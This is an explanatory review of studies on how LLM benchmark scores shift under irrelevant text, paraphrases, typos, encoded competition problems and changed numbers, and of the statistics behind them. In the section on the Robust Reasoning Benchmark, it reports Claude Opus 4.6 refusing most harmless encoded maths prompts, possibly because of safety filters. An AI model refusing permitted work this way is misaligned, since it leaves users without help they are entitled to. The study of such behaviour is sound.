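One way to avoid faulty paraphrases is to leave the question unchanged and put irrelevant text in front of it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, July 2026) does this with strings of random letters such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk". It uses ten of these texts, each about 10,000 tokens long, and tests eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions; and a checked version of SimpleQA.

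The models ran at temperature 1, so a single answer would have shown little. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice after each of the ten texts, which also makes 20. Let *s*₀ be a model's success rate on question *i* without added text, and *s*ⱼ its rate after text *j*. With *M* texts, the change for that question is

Δᵢ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_M) / *M* − *s*₀

Averaged over all *N* questions, Δᵢ gives the change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues define two further measures:

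- **Instability** is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction: (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / *N*.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the average fall among the 10% of questions where the model's success rate fell most.

On a ten-question test, a model's success rate could fall from 90% to 40% on one question, rise from 30% to 80% on another and stay the same on the other eight. Accuracy would not change. Instability would be (50 + 50) / 10 = 10 points, and worst-tail degradation would be 50 points, because the worst 10% of the test is the one question where the success rate fell.

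Both measures come out above zero even if the added text has no effect. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 13 points on average through luck alone. Instability counts that difference whichever way it goes, and worst-tail degradation picks out the unluckiest questions. To estimate the noise floor, the researchers used a bootstrap, which means drawing repeatedly from data already collected:

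1. For each question, take the 20 answers given without added text.
2. Draw from them at random, with replacement, to make one imitation "before" group and ten imitation "after" groups.
3. Calculate both measures from the imitation groups, where any change must be due to chance.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, average the results and subtract them from the measures for the real data.

Noise accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's raw results on MMLU-Pro, with 2.2 of the 4.6 points of instability and 10.6 of the 20.6 points of worst-tail degradation. The table compares its corrected results with those of Mistral-Large-3, which had the most severe falls. All figures are percentage points, and both models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

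| Benchmark | GPT-5.5: accuracy change | Instability | Worst tail | Mistral-Large-3: accuracy change | Instability | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPQA | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| SimpleQA | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

On GPQA, Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3 points of accuracy overall, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by more than 50 points. To check that chance had not inflated this fall, the researchers picked the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured the fall on the other half. The result was 62 points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 75. The low figures for Humanity's Last Exam are weaker evidence of stability, because GPT-5.5 answered only 13% of those questions correctly to begin with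 and Mistral-Large-3 only 5%, so neither success rate could fall far.

Instability doesn't show whether the nonsense text helped or hurt. The highest instability in the study was 13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, where the nonsense raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Some of GPT-5.4's answers improved and others got worse. Asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the random letters and correctly chose E with them. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without the random letters, it first picked 19 and then corrected itself to 20. With them, it picked 19 and didn't correct it.

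### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that the same questions are fragile across models. They correlated the changes Δᵢ between every pair of models, and the average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, the sets of worst-affected questions overlapped only slightly more than random sets would. This suggests that testers can't use one model to find fragile questions and remove them for all models.

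Noise can hide a correlation, so they also checked how well each model's changes agreed between two halves of its answers. On MMLU-Pro, the agreement was good enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have shown up as at least 0.22. The check is weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, where some models' changes were barely reproducible. Judges' ratings of how ambiguous a question was didn't predict the changes in GPT-5.4's results. The model's uncertainty, measured by how much its answers varied without added text, modestly predicted the size of the change (a correlation of 0.21) but not its direction.

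Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause measurable instability. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. The length of the nonsense also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with a short text will therefore miss most of the questions that a long one affects.

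People don't normally put 10,000 tokens of random letters before a question, so the researchers tried more natural material on GPT-5.4, including web pages and a conversation of 20 earlier, unrelated questions and answers. All of it caused instability, and the conversation caused the most. The conversation is closer to ordinary use because people often ask a chatbot about several unrelated things in one session.

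Reasoning before answering helped a lot. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low reasoning effort sharply reduced both measures on MMLU-Pro, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, its calculation errors largely disappeared, though it still sometimes misread the problem or applied the wrong rule. The older GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, but prompting it to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The cut was smaller on SimpleQA, perhaps because reasoning helps less when the model can't recall a fact. The results in the table therefore probably overstate the problem for people who use these models with reasoning on.

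### Does one right answer reveal hidden knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues treat any-variant accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows. When GPT-4.1 got the original wording of a SimpleQA question wrong, it answered at least one paraphrase correctly 20% of the time. They argue that guesses can't explain this, because the questions are open-ended. Even someone who knows the answer is a city has thousands of cities to choose from. On this view, the model knew the fact but didn't recall it when given some wordings.

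Other research makes hidden knowledge plausible. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. It estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, and that many of their errors were failures of recall, especially for obscure facts and for questions that asked about a fact in reverse. Reasoning helped the models recall some of these facts. But even if models have hidden knowledge in general, one correct answer doesn't prove it in a particular case.

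However, more attempts produce more lucky guesses as well as more failures. With eight paraphrases, an independent 2.8% chance of success on each is enough to produce at least one correct answer 20% of the time, the rate found for GPT-4.1. Models also rarely have to guess among thousands of possible answers. For example, one SimpleQA question asks which football team came second in a Champions League group. A model that remembers the four teams but not their order has a one-in-four chance of being right without knowing the answer.

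Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, make the same objection to Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. In one set of probability problems, the answers took only 30 different values, and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts at each. Faghih and colleagues reply that their method differs because they switched off random sampling and varied only the wording. That makes the answer to each wording repeatable, but it doesn't rule out luck. If a model doesn't know the answer, rewording the question can change its guess much as a new random draw would.

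Their own test of a remedy gives some support to the sceptical reading. They had models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of the seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5 improved from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Of the answers it gave, the correct share fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on both counts, so paraphrasing may have helped it recall a few facts, but for GPT-3.5 the simplest explanation is that it guessed more.

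A direct test would compare eight paraphrases with eight repeats of the original wording, at a temperature that allows the answers to vary. If the paraphrases produced correct answers to clearly more questions than the repeats did, rewording would be bringing out correct answers that repetition doesn't. Faghih and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if the model succeeds in at least a set share of its attempts. Any-variant accuracy corresponds to the lowest possible threshold and strict accuracy to the highest, and the thresholds in between show how reliably a model succeeds. On a set of mathematics problems unlike its training examples, the original Qwen2.5-7B's occasional successes were a poor guide to what it could do reliably. It solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four-fifths.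 After one form of reinforcement learning on similar problems, the shares were 34% and 23%.

Even a modest threshold makes it much harder to pass by luck. If a model has a 3% chance of guessing right on each of nine wordings, and its guesses are independent, it gets at least one right 24% of the time but at least three right only 0.2% of the time. A model that makes the same lucky guess for every wording would still pass. Strict accuracy, the most demanding threshold, is good at excluding luck. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of guessing a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten at about one in ten million. But strict accuracy can underestimate a model that knows the answer, because one slip or one faulty paraphrase is enough to fail the question.

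## How much do the strongest models still depend on wording?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In the October version of their Brittlebench paper, Romanou and colleagues report that frontier models (the strongest of their time) are about as sensitive to wording as smaller open ones. Golikov and colleagues made much harsher changes to competition mathematics problems, yet two of the three leading models they tested did almost as well as on the originals. The studies used different models, settings and kinds of change, so both could be right about what they tested.

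### Separating difficulty from wording

Brittlebench gives a model each question in its original form and in 15 altered forms, and marks every answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The marks vary partly because some questions are harder than others, and partly because the same question can get a right answer in one form and a wrong answer in another. If *p*ᵢ is the share of wordings in which the model gets question *i* right, the total variance of the marks splits exactly into two parts:

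total variance = variance of *p*ᵢ across questions + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The first part reflects difficulty and the second reflects wording. A question adds nothing to the second part if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most, 0.25, if the model gets it right half the time. Romanou and colleagues divide the second part by the total and call the result brittleness, or the wording share.

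If a model gets 80 of 100 test questions right in every wording, 10 wrong in every wording and 10 right in half of the wordings, its accuracy is 85% and the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The ten unstable questions contribute 10 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.025, so wording accounts for about 20% of the variance (0.025 / 0.1275).

By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The share of answers that change can be smaller than the share of variance. In the example, wording accounts for 20% of the variance even though the answers to 90% of the questions never change.

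The share can also rise while a model becomes more stable. If the model in the example improves until it always gets 95 questions right and gets the other 5 right half the time, it has half as many unstable questions, but its wording share rises to 51% because the questions now differ little in difficulty. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for MMLU and GPQA, where wording made up more than half of the variance. This is plausible for MMLU, which is nearly saturated, but guessing may matter more for GPQA's graduate-level questions, at least in the smaller models. A model that guessed afresh at every wording would have a share close to 100%.

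Some of the measured share is also noise. Brittlebench collects only one answer per wording, which can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between answers, so it describes the share as an upper bound. If the ten unstable questions in the example were just as unstable when repeated word for word, none of the 20% would be due to wording.

### Which changes lowered the scores

The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Before any change, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%.

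| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Small words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| A role for the model to play | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Paraphrase: new vocabulary | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase: new sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 |
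| Paraphrase: no restrictions | −0.1 | 4.6 |

Claude lost points mainly when the text was heavily damaged. Paraphrases left its accuracy almost unchanged, so people who reword a question in clear sentences can expect about the same average accuracy, although individual answers may still change.

GPT-5's results are harder to explain. Ten different changes each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, including adding spaces around punctuation, which a reader would barely notice. Padding the prompt with spaces or line breaks did not lower it at all. Such different changes would not normally have such similar effects, so something else may have differed between the runs. The losses also varied across the six benchmarks, and resampling them gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for the loss from GPT-5's worst paraphrase. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which left its original score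 below the 81.5% of Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model. Romanou and colleagues chose this setting because many people test GPT-5 that way to save money, but it is a poor guide to the model's best performance.

The claim that frontier models are no steadier than open ones holds when words are damaged but not when the prompt is padded. The worst damage to words lowered scores by 7 to 9 points for the open models, 6.5 for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. With five quotation marks added at each end of the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.6 points and Qwen3-8B lost 16.5, while Claude and GPT-5 each lost less than 2.

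### Competition problems in code

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark uses problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Golikov and colleagues apply 13 changes to the problems, each of which a program can undo exactly. For example, they reverse the letters of every word, alternate the words of two different problems, or write the text into a grid that must be read in a zigzag. For 12 of the changes, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to decode the problem before solving it. The other change inserts "not not" before adjectives and numbers, which needs no explanation because the two words cancel out.

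The three proprietary models ran at high reasoning settings and made eight attempts at each problem. On average, the changes lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Among the open models, accuracy fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B.

Every model did fairly well when the changes only swapped or added words, but the open models' scores collapsed when a change broke words into separate characters. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the zigzag ran along the rows of the grid, solved only 65% when it ran down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from recovering the text. Some attempts probably also hit the 32,000-token limit. On one grid task, Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 tokens and solved no problems.

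Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, as much as the weakest open models, mostly because it refused the great majority of prompts that involved rearranged symbols, and each refusal counted as a failure. Golikov and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety filters mistook the encoded problems for attempts to smuggle in a forbidden request, since people do use encodings for that purpose, but they ran no experiment to test this. The 52% loss fairly reflects how useful Claude was on these prompts, but it is a poor measure of whether Claude could have solved them.

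### Several problems in one prompt

Decoding makes a model write a lot before it reaches the mathematics, and the extra length alone might cause mistakes. To test this without decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary AIME problems into one prompt, told the model to solve them all and scored only the last. The problems were unrelated, so a model that treated each one separately would do as well on the last problem as it does when given that problem alone.

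All five open models did worse on the last problem when others came before it. They ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and being larger did not prevent the drop. The proprietary models' performance dropped less, but because of the cost, the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four problems.

Golikov and colleagues also measured attention in three of the open models. Attention is the weights that control how much each earlier token influences the next one. While a model worked on the fourth problem, its middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three. They conclude that working from earlier problems interferes with work on the current one. The measurements fit that explanation but don't prove it, because some attention to earlier text may be harmless. A stronger test would block that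 attention and check whether accuracy recovers.

### Why the two studies differ

Reasoning effort is the obvious possible explanation for the different results. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in one study, while its successor, GPT-5.4, used the highest setting in the other. The experiments with irrelevant text described earlier support this explanation, since even low effort made GPT-5.4 much steadier, but the work on damaged text is evidence against it.

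Romanou and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step on questions with typing errors, deleted words or extra spaces, but this reduced its average fall only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. (Both figures are smaller than those in the table, partly because they pool the questions from all benchmarks and leave out any whose answer the software couldn't extract.) GPT-5, acting as a judge, also rated Claude's reasoning as slightly worse on the altered questions, which suggests that the changes harm the reasoning as well as the final answers.

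*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that typos reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more when the model used reasoning. The study tested it on four benchmarks after replacing one character with a neighbouring key in a tenth of the words. Accuracy started at about 91% in both settings and fell by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 points with high reasoning effort. The GPT-5.4 runs used samples of only 100 questions, so chance may account for part of the gap. Some of the altered questions may also have been impossible to answer correctly. Damaged numbers contributed most to the failures on GSM8K, and if a typo changes 8 rolls to 9, the model can't recover the original number by reasoning.

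Reasoning does not reliably make a model's judgements more consistent across wordings. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models look at recordings of robots and score from 1 to 5 how far each robot had got with its instruction. They then reworded the instruction and kept the recording the same. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's scores became more consistent, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model became less consistent.

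Answer-only prompts could also matter, because a model that has to reply with a single letter can't work through a damaged sentence first. It is unclear how far this applies to Brittlebench, because the main text describes a prompt for the answer letter, but the instruction in the appendix allows any amount of reasoning before it. Golikov and colleagues always asked for step-by-step work.

A more basic difference is that an encoded AIME problem keeps all its information, and the model is told how to decode it. Brittlebench gives no warning, and its typing errors and deletions sometimes destroy information. As noted earlier, people would probably find about 6% of its riskiest variants damaged. If Claude could only guess among four options on those, its accuracy would fall by 0.06 × (79 − 25), or about 3 points, which is most of what it lost to typing errors. Damaged questions usually still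 contain some clues, so this estimate is close to a worst case, but they could explain a good part of the fall.

Brittlebench's use of single runs explains less of the difference in results. Random variation inflates the share of score variation that the paper attributes to wording, but it is as likely to raise an average score as to lower it. It does exaggerate the headline falls somewhat, because the paper reports the most harmful change in each group. Golikov and colleagues averaged over repeated attempts, which removes much of this noise. However, they used problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, which are old and which the best models almost always solve. A model that finds a problem easy can put more effort into decoding it, so the same encodings might lower GPT-5.4's score by more than 3% on mathematics at the edge of its ability.

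The results most likely mean that strong models can recover altered text when they know how it was altered and have room to reason, but still lose a few points when the text is heavily altered without warning. Neither study tested one model on both sets of changes, with repeated runs at several levels of effort. Doing so would show which condition matters most.

### Changing words and changing grammar

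When a paraphrase causes a failure, the cause could be either the new vocabulary or the new sentence structure. *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, from February 2026, tests the two separately. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each question once with synonyms and once with different grammar, such as by changing an active sentence to a passive one. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points and grammatical changes by 1.6. The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of language.

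One of their own examples suggests another explanation. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more essential to survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes this answer to "Ladder of necessities" and a rival option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". These are established technical terms, so replacing them makes the question harder for people as well, because a student who has learned the name of Maslow's theory must now recognise it from synonyms.

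The results on other tests fit this explanation. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer in a passage, the researchers told Llama not to change the answer's wording. The gap between synonyms and grammatical changes nearly disappeared there. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and grammatical changes by 2.7, on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. In Brittlebench, where GPT-4o paraphrased the question, new sentence structure lowered the scores of both Claude and GPT-5 slightly more than new vocabulary did.

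In contrast to the MMLU result, Jeung and colleagues found that changing words usually affected models less than changing grammar. They counted how often a model judged the same robot recording a failure under one wording and a success under another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened with 5% of recordings when only words changed, 14% when the grammar changed and 16% when an instruction to act became a description of the goal. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 15%, 20% and 30%. They used a paraphrase only if three models all found no difference in meaning. Each kind of change used a different set of recordings, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the other models showed the same tendency. The larger effect of synonyms may therefore be specific to tests like MMLU, where the exact term is part of what the question tests.

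### Do rankings survive?

If every model's score fell but their order stayed the same, the fall wouldn't matter much for choosing between them. In Brittlebench, a single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. By contrast, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of 34 models stayed largely the same on all six benchmarks, although 28 of the models scored lower on paraphrased MMLU questions than on the originals. The study used five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and required the models to reply with only the number of an option.

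Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies count. Brittlebench's 63% includes every case in which any two of the six models changed places. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If *d* is the share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders, and there are no ties,

τ = 1 − 2*d*

Their values were all above 0.9, so fewer than about 5% of pairs changed order. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so more than 20 could still have switched. Most of the other pairs were too far apart to switch, because the models' average scores ranged from 24%, which is no better than guessing, to 87%. The top five were only about one point apart, and a change of order among them would affect which model someone chose.

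The effect of rewording also depends on the type of test. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, τ was 0.98 or higher on MMLU, which corresponds to two or three reversals among 253 pairs. On SQuAD and a test with open-ended clinical questions, τ ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, or roughly 9 to 16 reversals. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD when only the grammar changed.

In Brittlebench, padding such as added quotation marks or line breaks changed the model rankings more than paraphrasing did. Brittlebench uses a different correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap places. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation averaged 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, 0.67 for added quotation marks and 0.63 for added line breaks. The 63% figure leaves out Claude and GPT-5, but their published averages allow a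 rough check. Claude stayed ahead of GPT-5 under all 15 changes. Qwen3-32B led Claude by 2.9 points on the original questions but fell behind it when typing errors, spaces or line breaks were added. A 3-point lead on one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, but a 10-point lead would have held under nearly every change in these studies except padding.

### Models released since summer 2026

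No one seems to have run a study comparable to either main study on the models released since summer 2026. The closest evidence comes from two papers that reworded prompts as a side experiment.

*AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on wildfire tasks. In one task, models estimated fire danger and were scored from 0 to 1 on how well their probabilities picked out the real fires. With the original prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.697 and Claude Opus 5 second with 0.688. A reworded prompt raised Claude's score to 0.731 and lowered Gemini's to 0.648. Each figure comes from a single run on 386 cases, so the changes may be noise, but a test with only one wording would not have revealed them.

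In another task, the models could search a database of past fires. Where questions used the database's exact terms, the researchers replaced them with plain words. The four proprietary models still answered at least 99% correctly, while the two open models, which had answered about 89% correctly before the rewording, fell further behind. Wording may hardly matter when a strong model can look up the answer.

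*AlienBench* (2026) tests even newer models, but it scores the novelty of creative writing, which has no right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of four models under the original prompt and one of the five rewordings. It tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash under another and did not lead under the other three. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 depending on the wording. Each average is based on only ten responses, and rewording a creative task can change what is being asked. Two of the rewordings raised the average scores of all four models, perhaps because they led to stranger ideas.

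## When a score falls on a changed question, has the model been memorising?

Paraphrasing or encoding a question doesn't change its correct answer, but a tester who suspects memorisation usually does change the answer. Suppose the baker now has seven boxes, so the correct answer is 41 rolls left instead of 33. A model that still replies 33 is probably reciting the original answer, while one that replies 40 more likely made an arithmetic mistake. Both replies lower the score by the same amount, so the fall alone can't show whether the model recited or miscalculated.

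Models can memorise methods as well as answers. When the numbers in a question change, a memorised answer no longer works but a memorised method still does. To catch a model that applies a familiar method blindly, the tester needs a question that looks familiar but requires a different method. The best-known dispute in this field began with tests that changed the numbers, and soon became an argument about whether language models reason at all.

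### Fifty versions of each problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned each of 100 school word problems from the GSM8K test set into a template. In one problem, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys. The tube must hold 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The researchers filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers, then arranged the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 tests, each with one version of every problem.

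They first released the study in October 2024 and tested 25 models of that time. They also made a version of each problem with an extra clause that was meant to be irrelevant. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
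| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

The middle column rules out the possibility that the models were only reciting stored answers. A model doing that would score close to zero once the numbers changed, but even Phi-2 kept more than three-quarters of its score. Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. Gemma-2-9B scored 88.6% when only the names changed, 83.1% when only the numbers changed and 79.1% when both did.

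Mirzadeh and colleagues report that every model did worse on the new versions of the questions, but they compared those results with scores on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems. The templates for the new versions came from only 100 of those problems. Compared with their scores on those 100, o1-mini did 1.5 points better on the new versions and the chat version of Llama 3 8B did 0.6 points better.

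Adding two more relevant clauses to each problem lowered the scores further, to 44.8% for Phi-3.5-mini and 88.0% for GPT-4o, while o1-preview stayed at 94.0%. The scores also varied more from one test to the next, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were matching patterns. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied in a blog post that a model that reasons correctly but sometimes slips would show both effects. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get all the steps right in 77% of five-step problems and 60% of ten-step problems. Scores also vary most near 50%, so the variation grows as a high score falls towards that level.

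Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores the most. In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Based on such results, the researchers hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

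### Why 5,000 questions are not 5,000 pieces of evidence

To check whether the drops in score on questions with new numbers were due to chance, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 test scores with its score on the original questions. Gemma-2-9B's 50 scores averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The standard error of that average is therefore 3.0 / √50, or 0.42 points, and the original score of 87% is almost 19 standard errors above it.

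This calculation treats the 87% as exact, although it comes from a single version of each problem. If the original numbers were no easier than the new ones, the original test would be a fifty-first test, and its score would vary as much as the other 50 do. The 87% would then be 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by luck about 1% of the time. That is still evidence of a fall, but much weaker evidence than 19 standard errors suggests. By the researchers' method, o1-mini did significantly better on the new versions, although the difference was only one or two questions in a hundred.

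The 50 versions of a problem are also very alike. A model that can't work out a percentage discount will fail nearly every version of a discount problem, and after the first few failures the rest add little information. Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions. If a test has *N* questions in groups of *m*, and ρ is the share of the variance in the marks that lies between groups,

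effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For Gemma-2-9B, the published spread implies that ρ is about 0.46. The 5,000 questions are therefore equivalent to 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.46) ≈ 210 independent questions for estimating how well the model does on school problems in general.

Ivanova and colleagues retested the differences in November 2024, using only the published averages. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions of the questions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results, for the base models Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B, were probably copying errors. The published table gives each base model exactly the same score and spread on the new questions as its chat model, with a score of 25.6% for the Gemma pair and 74.6% for the Llama pair. When other researchers later reran the base models, Gemma-7B's score fell by 0.3 points instead of 24, and Llama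 3 8B's fell by 7.6 points instead of rising by 13.6.

### The mixed-effects analysis

That rerun came from Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They tested 20 of the open models again, which gave them a mark for every question, and analysed the marks with a mixed-effects model. If *P* is the probability that a language model answers a question correctly,

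log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*V* + *u*ₜ

Here *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term *u*ₜ measures how easy problem *t* is for the language model, and is the same for the original and all 50 versions. It is called a random effect because the analysis treats the 100 problems as a sample from a larger population. The quantity of interest is the fixed effect β₁, which measures how much harder the new versions are after accounting for each problem's own difficulty.

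The result is easiest to read as an odds ratio, which is *e* raised to the power β₁. For Phi-2 it was 0.23. If Phi-2 solves an original problem 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. On a new version, the odds would be 4 × 0.23 = 0.92, or a 48% chance of success.

To measure the uncertainty, the researchers used a bootstrap that resampled whole problems instead of single answers. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew 100 problems with replacement, included the original and all 50 versions of each, and refitted the statistical model to see whether β₁ changed sign. Resampling whole problems avoids treating 50 near-copies of one problem as independent evidence.

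Eight of the 20 models scored significantly lower on the changed questions, and none scored significantly higher. Twenty tests at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average, so the researchers also applied a correction for multiple tests. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the fall is much less common than the original study implied, but their data support only the weaker claim that it is hard to establish for any one model. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a fall of 5.3 points. With only one original version of each problem, the analysis could barely detect a fall of 7 points. Mathstral-7B lost 6.9 points, which was just significant, while the chat version of Llama 3 8B lost 7.1, which was not. If each model had been equally likely to rise or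 fall, 19 falls would have been extremely unlikely. The models aren't independent, since several are versions of one another and all of them answered the same 100 originals, but the pattern still suggests that the originals were easier for these models. That may be because the models had seen them, or because the numbers were simpler.

### Larger numbers

The template for the toy problem draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that it can't produce the original problem, where those values were 62 and 14. Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in all the questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones.

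One version of the toy problem has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, which leaves 90 balls. Mistral-7B combined the right numbers but made two mistakes. It added the first three to 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from that sum instead of the reverse. It got −80 and wrote that the problem contained an error.

The researchers added a second fixed effect, γ, to separate the effect of number size from that of new versions. For each question, γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits. It is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for the version with 238 toys. For Phi-2, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so a difference of 2.2 units nearly halves them.

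Among the eight models with significant falls, four did worse as the numbers grew. After adjustment for the size of the numbers, the effect of new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight, but larger numbers may not explain all four falls. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers probably accounted for a good part of the fall. For Gemma-2B, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, even though the effect was no longer significant.

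Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the calculations that Gemma-2-9B wrote out. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8. Ivanova and colleagues estimated a larger effect for Phi-3.5-mini on the toy problem, where Mirzadeh's number ranges would lower its score by 4.5 points compared with more natural ones. Its total drop was 5.9 points, though one template may not be typical of the other 99.

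A more direct check is to have a computer do the arithmetic. When Długosz and colleagues asked Phi-2 for a short Python program and ran it, the model's score on the new versions rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its score on the originals rose only from 60% to 63%. So arithmetic was a large part of Phi-2's difficulty with the new versions. Memorisation could still have contributed, because a model that is weak at arithmetic will do better on sums it has seen before.

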